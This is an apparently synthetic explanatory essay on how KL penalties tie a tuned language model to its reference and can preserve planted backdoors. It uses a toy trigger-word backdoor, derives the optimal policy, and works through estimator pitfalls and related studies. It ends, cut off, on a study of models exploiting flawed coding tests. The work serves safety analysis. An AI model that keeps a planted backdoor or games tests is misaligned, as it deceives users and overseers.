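# KL penalties and the preservation of backdoors and hidden dispositions in a reference model

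## What a KL penalty does and what a reference model can hide

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep the model from drifting too far from an earlier model. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions in 1951. Developers mostly use the penalty late in training, when a model that already writes well learns to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems with checkable answers. They keep a frozen copy of the model they started from and penalize the model in training for differing from it. This assumes that the copy is worth staying close to. If the copy contains a planted behaviour, or a bad tendency that nobody has noticed, the penalty also discourages the model from moving away from that.

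### Policies, references and nats

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply to a prompt. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over replies, is called the *policy*. The frozen model is called the *reference model*, or anchor. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on tuning language models, that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

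For one prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is a sum over all possible replies:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(reply) × ln [ policy(reply) / reference(reply) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

In a simple example, a prompt allows only two replies, one brief and one long, and the reference picks each half the time. After some training, the policy picks the brief one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51. KL penalties normally use the first order, which heavily penalizes the policy for taking up something that the reference rarely does. Raising a reply from 1% to 50% gives a divergence of 1.61 nats, while lowering one from 50% to 1% gives only 0.64. If the reference gives a reply no probability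 at all, the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives it some, so the policy can never adopt it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains.

The training objective then has two parts:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL coefficient, β, sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. Suppose the brief reply earns a reward of 1 and the long one earns 0. Increasing the brief reply's probability from 50% to 90% raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that change is about 0.04, far less than the gain of 0.4. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, so the policy would score higher by staying at 50%. For any β above zero, the best possible policy is the reference with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

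Summing over every possible reply is infeasible, so the training code samples replies from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and takes the difference, which on average equals the divergence. The estimate reflects only the prompts in the training set and the replies the policy produces on them, so it can miss behaviours that appear only on unusual prompts.

Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course accompanying the textbook that the first work to tune language models on human feedback adjusted β during training. A controller raised β when the policy's divergence from the reference model exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. Developers have since moved to a small constant, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training library open-instruct, or to no penalty.

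### Four tuning methods and where the reference enters

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each token in them. It has no reference term, but the finished SFT model usually becomes the reference for the next stage of training.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes replies with higher-than-expected rewards more likely. A second network estimates the expected reward. PPO also clips each update to keep the policy close to the snapshot that generated the replies. This snapshot is updated during training, whereas the KL penalty uses a fixed reference model. *PR2* (2026) explains that the clipped objective works without a KL term, though developers often add one.

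*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples several replies to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas the standard GRPO code adds it directly to the training loss.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. For each reply, it takes the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. Training increases this value for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with β scaling the difference. Because the loss includes the reference model, standard DPO anchors the policy to it, even if this isn't described as a penalty.

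### Why developers anchor

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit them. Lambert's examples of the results are repeated text, sudden changes of language, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in an absurd answer. The reference model seldom produces such text, so the KL penalty discourages it. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point by describing what the reference carries, which is fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which replies are reasonable. A recent practical example is *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, whose developers kept the penalty to guard against language degradation, format drift and "exploitative outputs".

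Developers also want to keep abilities that the new reward does not test. With β at zero, the objective does not include the starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns new ones. There is decent evidence that drift and forgetting are correlated. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose experiments Lambert summarizes, found that KL drift measured only on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks. They also found that reinforcement learning drifts less than SFT even without a penalty, because the policy learns from replies it already had some chance of writing. Both findings concern useful skills, but KL divergence does not distinguish a skill from a planted habit, and there is no obvious reason why low drift should preserve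 skills yet remove planted habits.

A third use of the penalty is to keep the policy trying different things. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for turning questions into database queries, includes a run with no penalty (β = 0). Within about 40 steps, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell from roughly 0.40 to 0.10, and accuracy then stopped improving. A small penalty early in training slowed the drop in entropy.

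*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed KL penalty can fail to preserve even the behaviour everyone wants. The paper constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Before reaching a near-perfect score, a basic reinforcement learning method drives the probability of that answer almost to zero, with or without the penalty. The penalty must be weak for the policy to learn much, and a weak penalty strongly opposes the fall in probability only once the fall is severe. The example is artificial, with a single prompt and a simplified model, but it shows that anchoring to a model does not always preserve what the model could do.

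### How common the penalty is

Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. But training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code, has largely dropped it, because a checker is much harder to fool than a reward model.

Published recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept it in GRPO but varied its strength by domain, because a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed it, described this as common practice, and reported no resulting instability or over-optimization. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group found that on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less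 severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe has β = 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the reference model because two models would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

Huang and colleagues say that recipes for leading open models show little consensus even on which objective to optimize, and the sample above is consistent with this. But the sample covers only open work. The companies behind the strongest closed models mostly do not publish these settings, so outsiders cannot tell how often they use a KL penalty or how strong they make it.

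Earlier models can still shape the result when β is zero in the reinforcement learning stage. Olmo 3 went through DPO first, with a reference inside the loss. GLM-5 finishes with a distillation stage, in which the policy learns to match the probabilities of checkpoints from its own earlier stages. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its last mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models. The loss there is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the policy to each specialist, so the whole aim of the stage is to bring the policy close to other models. A count of recipes that contain a term labelled "KL penalty" would miss all three cases.

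### What a reference can hide

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Suppose somebody tunes a cooking assistant to end its reply with a fact about penguins whenever a message contains the word "marmalade". If a tester sends 200 messages containing that word and gets a penguin fact in 188 of the replies, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is 94%. Someone who asks only about soup would see an ordinary cooking assistant. Researchers often convert such rates to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. Here that is ln(0.94/0.06), or about 2.75.

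The term *hidden disposition* is broader and covers any unwanted tendency that ordinary testing does not show, whether or not anyone planted it. Even without a trigger word or an attacker, the same assistant might steer people toward one brand of pan late in long conversations because its training data was full of that brand's advertising.

Suppose a company adopts the marmalade assistant without knowing about the penguins. It freezes a copy as the reference and begins *clean post-training*, which is tuning done after pretraining, using data and rewards that contain no poison. The claim that the KL penalty will protect the penguins could mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

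It could mean that the penalty leaves the bad behaviour in place. This is hard to show because the behaviour may survive anyway. If no training prompt mentions marmalade, neither the reward nor the penalty directly affects the penguin behaviour, which may persist through *inertia*, because no training signal changed it. Inertia applies equally when there is no penalty (β = 0). To show that the penalty preserved the behaviour, an experimenter has to run the same training with and without the penalty and compare the ASR.

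The penalty could also move a corrected model back toward its old behavior. Suppose the company finds the problem, and tuning cuts the penguins from 94% of marmalade replies to 1%. On those prompts, the policy's KL divergence from its reference is now about 2.7 nats, and the penalty adds a *pull*, a training gradient toward the reference and so toward the penguins. How much of the behavior returns depends on β, how the reward scores penguins, and whether training includes any marmalade prompts.

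Practitioners watch the divergence during training, and Lambert notes that a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model. But a small value is poor evidence that the policy is safe when nobody knows where the reference model came from. An exact copy of the marmalade assistant, for example, has a divergence of zero and keeps all of the penguin behavior.

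## What the optimal policy keeps from its reference

For any given reward, reference and β, exactly one policy maximises the training objective. A few lines of algebra show why that policy is a reweighted copy of the reference and how much of a backdoor it keeps. Training moves towards this policy but may stop before reaching it.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over replies:

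Σ policy(reply) × reward(reply) − β × Σ policy(reply) × ln [ policy(reply) / reference(reply) ]

Both sums weight each reply by its probability under the policy, so they combine into one:

−β × Σ policy(reply) × ln [ policy(reply) / ( reference(reply) × exp(reward(reply)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the products in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their total Z. Dividing each product by Z gives a proper probability distribution, which is the reference tilted toward replies with high reward:

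tilted reference(reply) = reference(reply) × exp(reward(reply)/β) / Z

The objective is now β × ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ tilted reference). Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the tilted reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation for any reward function and every prompt in the training data. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is not quite true of a real network.

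*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus. An intermediate step shows that, at the optimum, reward − β × ln(policy/reference) has the same value for every reply. If one reply had a higher value than the rest, moving some probability to it would raise the objective.

In the earlier example of a brief reply worth 1 and a long reply worth 0, the reference gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 2, the formula multiplies the brief reply's probability by exp(0.5), about 1.65, and rescaling brings it to 62%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the brief reply's probability rises above 99.99%.

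As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, the rewritten objective also implies that a policy falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted reference.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. The reference is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the tilted reference is the posterior. In one of their examples, β is 1 and the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that the text is inoffensive. The optimal policy then writes what the reference would write, conditional on the text being inoffensive. They argue that the penalty keeps a model fluent and varied because the training updates a whole distribution,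 whereas maximizing reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring text.

In this reading, β controls the strength of the evidence. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe training with no penalty as an infinite update, which treats the reward as absolute truth, and training with a strong penalty as a modest update. They also suggest a bounded reward, to limit how far the update can move the model from its pretrained distribution. This is good advice if the pretrained distribution can be trusted, but if it contains a backdoor, the bound also limits how much training can do to remove it.

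DPO has no explicit reward, yet it aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

reward(reply) = β × ln [ policy(reply) / reference(reply) ] + β × ln Z

DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one reply to another equal the difference between their rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the DPO loss measures how well the remaining expression fits the raters' choices. A policy that fits those choices perfectly is the reference tilted by the reward they imply.

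The reference can therefore counteract the raters' preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when the reference favours the rejected reply, DPO must overcome the reference's odds. The loss tracks improvement relative to the reference, so a pair can appear learned well before the policy favours the preferred reply. Suppose the reference gives a bad reply 99 times for every good one, and training cuts those odds by a factor of 55. The reward implied by the policy now ranks the good reply higher, as the raters did, but the policy still gives the bad reply 64% of the time.

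### The log-odds of a bad behaviour

To apply the formula to a backdoor, sort all the replies to one prompt into bad and good. Assume that every bad reply earns the same reward and every good reply earns Δ more. The tilt then multiplies all the bad replies by one factor and all the good replies by another. Proportions inside each group stay as they were in the reference, a property that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states for any set of replies with equal reward. Adding up each group and dividing one total by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives:

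log-odds of bad under the best policy = log-odds of bad under the reference − Δ/β

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the equivalent formula for a checker that awards 1 to valid replies and 0 to the rest.

Suppose the marmalade assistant's habit is planted more thoroughly, so that it adds a penguin fact to 99% of its replies to marmalade prompts. The log-odds of adding a fact are then ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. For several values of Δ/β, the table shows how often the optimal policy adds a fact on those prompts and how far it diverges from the reference.

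| Δ/β | Example | Replies with a penguin fact | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Δ = 0, any β | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | Δ = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 97% | 0.01 |
| 3.3 | Δ = 1, β = 0.3 | 78% | 0.50 |
| 4.6 | Δ = 0.46, β = 0.1 | 50% | 1.61 |
| 9.2 | Δ = 0.92, β = 0.1 | 1% | 4.50 |
| 10 | Δ = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.45% | 4.56 |

With the same reward, β = 0.3 leaves the backdoor working in most replies, while β = 0.1 leaves it working in about one reply in 220. A mild penalty on penguin facts barely lowers the rate, as the second row shows. If the reward model scores replies with penguin facts higher than those without, Δ is negative and the rate goes up.

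The β needed for a given result depends heavily on the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the β needed for 90% valid replies as 0.45 if the reference is valid half the time, and 0.23 if it is valid a tenth of the time. By the same formula, the marmalade assistant, whose replies are clean 1% of the time, needs a β of about 0.15. A β copied from a published recipe could therefore nearly eliminate one backdoor and leave another mostly intact.

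For DPO, the reward gap corresponds to how often raters prefer the clean reply. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Bringing the penguins from 99% down to 1% would require raters to prefer the clean reply in about 71% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and in 99% at β = 0.5. Both figures assume that the comparisons include marmalade prompts and that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

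A high measured attack success rate is not enough to tell whether the optimal policy will mostly keep a backdoor or mostly lose it. If a tester sends 200 prompts that mention marmalade and gets 200 penguin facts, the true rate could be 99% or 99.999%. With a reward gap of Δ = 1 against the behaviour and a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy keeps the behaviour in 0.45% of replies to such prompts in the first case and 82% in the second. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Δ cannot exceed 1, so only a smaller β can push the rate lower.

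If the reference model sometimes produces an unwanted output, no finite reward brings the rate of that output to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper presents this as a protection against collapse onto a few outputs, but it applies equally to unwanted outputs.

### When the reward is silent

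The first row of the table is the clearest case of a KL penalty preserving a backdoor. If the bad and good replies earn the same reward, Δ is zero and β drops out of the formula. The optimal policy keeps the behaviour at 99% whether β is 10 or 0.001.

It doesn't matter whether equal rewards are high or low. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only differences in reward between replies to the same prompt affect it. Developers can easily give different replies equal rewards by accident. Suppose the company trains the assistant to convert recipe quantities, using a program that checks only the final number. A correct conversion earns 1 with or without a penguin fact after it.

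Without the penalty, this reward would not favour either kind of reply. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that a pass-or-fail reward gives the same top score to every policy that always passes, however that policy divides its probability among the passing replies. Among these policies, any KL penalty, however small, favours the one closest to the reference, which is the reference restricted to passing replies, with their relative proportions unchanged. If penguins are equally common among correct and incorrect conversions, they stay at 99%. A policy that passed just as often but had dropped the penguins would have a penalty about 4.6β higher, or 0.23 at β = 0.05. It would earn no extra reward to offset this, so the objective ranks it below the backdoored policy.

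This result holds for either order of the two models in the divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also gives the optimum for the reverse order, KL(reference ‖ policy), which divides each reply's reference probability by a term that falls as the reward rises. Replies with equal rewards are divided by the same term, so their relative proportions do not change. When the reward distinguishes between replies, the two orders give different results. For Δ = 1 and a backdoor with 99% probability under the reference, the usual order leaves 78% at β = 0.3 and 0.45% at β = 0.1, while the reverse order leaves about 30% and 10%. The usual order therefore preserves more of the backdoor when the penalty is strong and much less when it is weak.

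Real training may not preserve proportions so exactly. The derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that language models often cannot represent the tilted reference. In its demonstration, a checker accepts the nine of 27 possible three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot enforce the match directly. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single accepted sequence. Six of the other accepted sequences were left with almost no probability, although together they should have held about 49%.

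A policy that collapses in this way could lose a backdoor by accident or give the bad reply every time. If the reference already gives the bad reply 99% of the time, the second outcome seems more likely, because replies that the reference favours add less divergence. But the demonstration uses a very small model with no backdoor. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that the target itself tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, under either order of the divergence. If so, even a network that reached the optimum would lose some variety.

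### Bad replies that pass inspection

So far every bad reply has received the same low reward, but real reward models are rarely that consistent. Suppose the reward model gives 0 to 99 out of 100 penguin facts but misses the hundredth, which is subtler, and gives it 1, the same as a clean reply. With β = 0.1, the tilt almost eliminates the obvious penguin facts. In the reference, though, the subtle ones make up 0.99% of all replies and the clean ones 1%. Because both get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that ratio and gives a penguin fact about half the time. If the reward model had caught every penguin fact, the figure would have been 0.45%.

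Lowering β further hardly helps. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference conditioned on passing, and in this example about half of the passing replies contain a penguin fact that the reward model cannot detect. The share is this high because the 1% error rate applies to a behaviour that starts out 99 times as common as the alternative.

The general rule replaces each group's reward with a kind of average, β × ln of the mean of exp(reward/β), where the mean weights the group's replies by their probability under the reference. When β is small, the highest-scoring replies dominate this average, so the relevant Δ is the gap between the best-scoring good replies and the best-scoring bad ones. Testing a reward model on typical bad replies can therefore overstate what training against it will remove.

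Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative for requirements that admit no exceptions, such as a dialogue system that must never swear. Their target is the reference distribution with every forbidden text removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for forbidden texts. This would remove a backdoor completely, but only if every bad reply is recognized. Any that go unrecognized remain in the target.

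### The cost of removal

Completely removing a behaviour that has probability p under the reference requires a divergence of at least −ln(1−p) nats. Deleting the bad replies and scaling up the good ones evenly achieves this minimum. Each good reply's probability then rises by a factor of 1/(1−p), and the divergence is the logarithm of that factor. Any other way of removing the behaviour also changes the proportions among the good replies, which increases the divergence.

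Eliminating a behaviour that the reference produces 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of at least 0.01 nats. At 99%, the minimum is 4.6 nats, about 460 times as much. The KL penalty therefore does little to preserve rare behaviours but strongly favours keeping common ones. A successful backdoor occurs almost every time on triggered prompts, however rare it is overall. To remove it, the policy must give clean replies that the reference almost never gives on those prompts, and the KL divergence in its usual order penalizes this heavily.

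Part of the difference is that there is more behaviour to remove, though removing more of it also earns more reward. Even after accounting for both, the entrenched behaviour is harder to remove. Complete removal scores better than leaving the reference unchanged when Δ × p is greater than β × −ln(1−p). For the 1% behaviour, Δ has to be only slightly larger than β. For the 99% behaviour, it has to be about 4.7 times β. At β = 0.3, a reward gap of 1 is therefore too small for complete removal of the 99% behaviour to beat the reference, and the optimal policy still shows that behaviour 78% of the time.

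The same arithmetic gives a floor on what survives. Suppose a policy's divergence from the reference on a marmalade prompt is at most 0.5 nats. If q is its rate of penguin facts, then

q × ln(q/0.99) + (1−q) × ln((1−q)/0.01) ≤ 0.5

because sorting replies into two groups can only lower a KL divergence, never raise it. The smallest q that satisfies this is about 78%. The floor is 92% for a limit of 0.1 nats, 64% for 1 nat and 23% for 3 nats. The reward and the training algorithm play no part in the calculation, so these floors apply to any policy that stays within the limit on that prompt, including one that never reached its optimum. Limits on divergence also put a ceiling on how much new bad behaviour a policy can acquire, which is a separate calculation.

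These figures are for whole replies. A reply's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so a reported average of 0.01 nats per token over 500-token replies means 5 nats per reply. That much divergence on the marmalade prompts would be enough to remove the 99% behaviour.

### One prompt and the average over prompts

Training software usually reports divergence averaged over many prompts, so a large change on a rare prompt can barely affect the reported figure. If one training prompt in a million contains the trigger word "marmalade", completely removing the backdoor's penguin response adds 4.6 nats on that prompt but only about 0.0000046 nats to the average. A limit on average divergence therefore does not by itself prevent the removal, and nobody could tell from the average whether it had happened.

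The rarity of a prompt does not change the optimum either. The objective averages over prompts, and an unrestricted policy can be optimized for each prompt separately. Making a prompt rarer scales down its reward and its penalty by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.3, the optimal policy keeps penguins in 78% of replies to marmalade prompts, whether marmalade appears in every prompt or in one out of a million.

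This still holds when developers set a target for average divergence and let a controller adjust β, as in the early work on human feedback. The controller settles on one β for all prompts, and ordinary prompts almost entirely determine it. If keeping the ordinary replies near the target takes a β of 0.3, then divergence on the marmalade prompts is also penalized at 0.3. The policy could remove the backdoor and still stay near the target average, but the divergence this requires is penalized at the same rate as any other.

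Some theoretical work therefore assumes more than a small average divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* assumes that any policy within a limit on average divergence also satisfies a limit on every prompt, under which no reply can become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under the reference. The second limit does not follow from the first, and it greatly affects how much of a backdoor can be removed. Removing the penguin fact from every marmalade reply raises the share of clean replies from 1% to 100%, a factor of 100. If the fixed number were 50, clean replies could reach 50% at most, and at least half of the marmalade replies would keep their penguin fact.

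This analysis doesn't apply to a prompt that never occurs in training, where a backdoor may persist simply because nothing in training changes it. When the prompt does occur but the reward doesn't distinguish between responses to it, the KL penalty makes the reference's 99% rate optimal.

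## How the pull acts during training

When training stops before reaching the optimum, how much of a backdoor remains depends on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update to the model's weights. The reward and the KL penalty both contribute to the gradient, but the penalty contributes nothing at the start of training.

### From zero to a spring

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the gradient of the divergence as an average over replies that the policy samples:

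average of ln [ policy(reply) / reference(reply) ] × ∇ ln policy(reply)

Here ∇ ln policy(reply) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of that reply. Training steps go against the penalty's gradient, so they make a reply less likely if the policy gives it more often than the reference does, and more likely if the policy gives it less often. When training begins, the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 for every reply and its logarithm is 0. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero however large β is, and the penalty can pull the policy back only after something else has moved it.

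The pull grows as the model moves away from the reference. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that close to the reference the divergence is roughly quadratic in the weight changes. Moving twice as far therefore roughly doubles the pull, and for the same change, the pull is stronger on weights that strongly affect the output. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that the penalty may hardly affect training while the two models are close, but hinders it when developers want the model to move far from the reference.

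The marmalade assistant adds a penguin fact to 99% of its replies. In this example, replies with a penguin fact earn Δ = 1 less reward, β = 0.1, and training adjusts the log-odds of a penguin fact as a single number. If q is the current fraction of replies with a penguin fact, the reward lowers the log-odds at a rate of q(1−q) × Δ. The penalty raises them at a rate of q(1−q) × β × (4.6 − current log-odds), where 4.6 is the log-odds under the reference. The penalty has no effect when q is 99%, but it cancels 46% of the reward's effect when q is 50% and 92% when q is 1%. The two balance once the log-odds have fallen by Δ/β, which is the optimum derived earlier.

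### What the training code computes

Many training programs do not compute this gradient correctly. The simple estimate described earlier, the difference in log-probabilities, is known as k1. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the right gradient, but some code instead puts k1 in the training loss and lets the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient averages zero, because probabilities add up to one. Training then does not pull the policy toward the reference, even though the code contains a KL penalty and a divergence appears in the logs. In a test with 100 possible outputs, a policy trained this way drifted further from its reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also concludes that k1 in the loss adds some noise but no penalty.

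GRPO normally uses another estimate, k3, which adds a correction term to reduce noise. Differentiating k3 in the loss does produce a pull, but that of the KL in the reverse order, KL(reference ‖ policy). Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the correction term. The two versions compare as follows for the marmalade assistant.

| Replies with a penguin fact | Pull as a share of the reward's push, usual order | Pull as a share of the reward's push, GRPO's k3 |
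|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 24% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 20% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% | 990% |

GRPO's version of the penalty pulls less at first and far more at the end, so the frequency of penguins levels off at the 10% calculated earlier for the reverse order. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the choice of version made little difference because the policy stayed close to the reference. The choice mattered when they trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter reference, which it started far from.

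The table shows averages over many samples. If penguins are down to 1% of replies, a group of 16 replies to a marmalade prompt contains none about 85% of the time, and in GRPO such a group supplies almost no pull toward penguins. The pull comes mostly from the occasional group that contains one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes this as a danger to useful skills, since a batch may contain no examples of an old behaviour once the model rarely produces it. The same effect should also make a nearly eliminated backdoor slower to return.

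### When training includes the trigger

If training includes marmalade prompts and the reward penalizes penguins, the KL penalty does nothing to prevent the first reductions in penguins and resists mostly late in the process. The danger is greater if the company later changes the reward but keeps the original reference. Suppose a first stage cuts the penguin rate to 1%, and a second stage rewards only correct recipe conversions. If the second stage includes marmalade prompts, nothing opposes the penalty's pull toward the reference on those prompts, and with enough training the penguin rate would return to 99%.

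If the reward has never depended on whether a reply mentions penguins, neither the reward nor the KL penalty initially changes how often the model mentions them. The penalty takes effect only once something else shifts that rate, such as chance differences between sampled replies or weight changes from training on other prompts. It then pulls the rate back to the reference model's.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that under GRPO, when every reply to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward term contributes nothing for that prompt but the KL term still does. If the assistant always converts marmalade quantities correctly, those prompts only pull it toward the reference model. He, Liu and colleagues drop such prompts from each batch, because leaving them in raises the relative weight of the penalty and may make training less stable. This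 filter would also stop the penalty from directly preserving the penguins, though that is not its purpose.

### When the trigger never appears

If no training prompt mentions marmalade, the penalty has no direct effect on the penguin behavior. Luo and colleagues identify the same gap in the usual explanation of how KL penalties prevent forgetting. They prove a limit on how much performance on an old task can change, but the limit depends on the KL divergence on that task's prompts. A similar guarantee for a backdoor would require the divergence on triggered prompts, which nobody measures if the trigger is unknown.

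They also trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, with and without GRPO's KL penalty. In the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after all five tasks was 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. But the penalty did not consistently help across the three model sizes tested, and it reduced how much all three learned from each new task. A penalty on current prompts can therefore help preserve behaviour on prompts outside the current training data, but not reliably.

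A KL penalty on one set of prompts can help preserve a hidden behavior that appears on other prompts, because the same weights produce the replies to every prompt. Suppose the reference model has a hidden tendency to mention penguins, and tuning has removed it while also slightly changing the replies about soup. A penalty on soup prompts pulls those replies back. For small changes, the quadratic approximation of the penalty implies that this moves the weights partly toward the reference's weights, which still produce the penguin mentions. If removing the tendency left the soup replies exactly as they were, this indirect pull is zero.

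Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that such side effects can occur. In these experiments, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher by imitating outputs unrelated to that trait. For example, it can acquire a fondness for cats from the teacher's lists of numbers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that the theory requires the student to start close to the teacher and covers only a single training step. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the first step moves the student partly toward the teacher if the imitated outputs reflect how the teacher has changed, but later steps may not.

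The effect also seems fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it did not appear in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when training could change all the weights. It did appear when the training combined a low-rank method, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, with an optimizer such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. These experiments involved preferences, so they do not show whether a penalty on clean prompts could revive a trigger.

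Inertia is a simpler explanation for most backdoors that survive training without their trigger. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty kept 72.5% of these heads in use, compared with 59.0% for SFT, even though it changed the model's outputs more. This is one small model, but the result suggests that a model's internal machinery can survive considerable changes in its replies.

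### Two measurements of the pull

The Skywork team (He et al.) measured a KL penalty bringing a policy back toward its reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems with checkable answers, using GRPO's k3 penalty at β = 0.001. From the resulting checkpoint, they started two second-stage runs, one with the same penalty and one with β = 0. In the run with the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference fell rapidly toward zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving much once the policy was close to the reference again. The team set β to zero in every stage for the models it released.

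The strength of the pull is surprising at first, because Δ/β is 1,000 when a correct answer is worth 1. Reply length probably explains part of it. The family of models that the team started from writes more than 10,000 tokens per reply on this benchmark, so a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats per reply, for a penalty of 0.1. A β that looks negligible can therefore pull hard on long reasoning. Removing the penguins completely would add only about 4.6 nats, or a penalty of 0.0046, so almost any reward against them would outweigh it. But if the reward did not distinguish between replies with and without penguins, nothing would oppose even this small pull.

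In the Skywork experiment, the whole policy moved back. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported experiments in which a weak penalty held one part of the reply in place while the reward changed another. The researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5, on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The training environment contained three known flaws that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the instructions, the researchers described the flaws and asked the models not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests.

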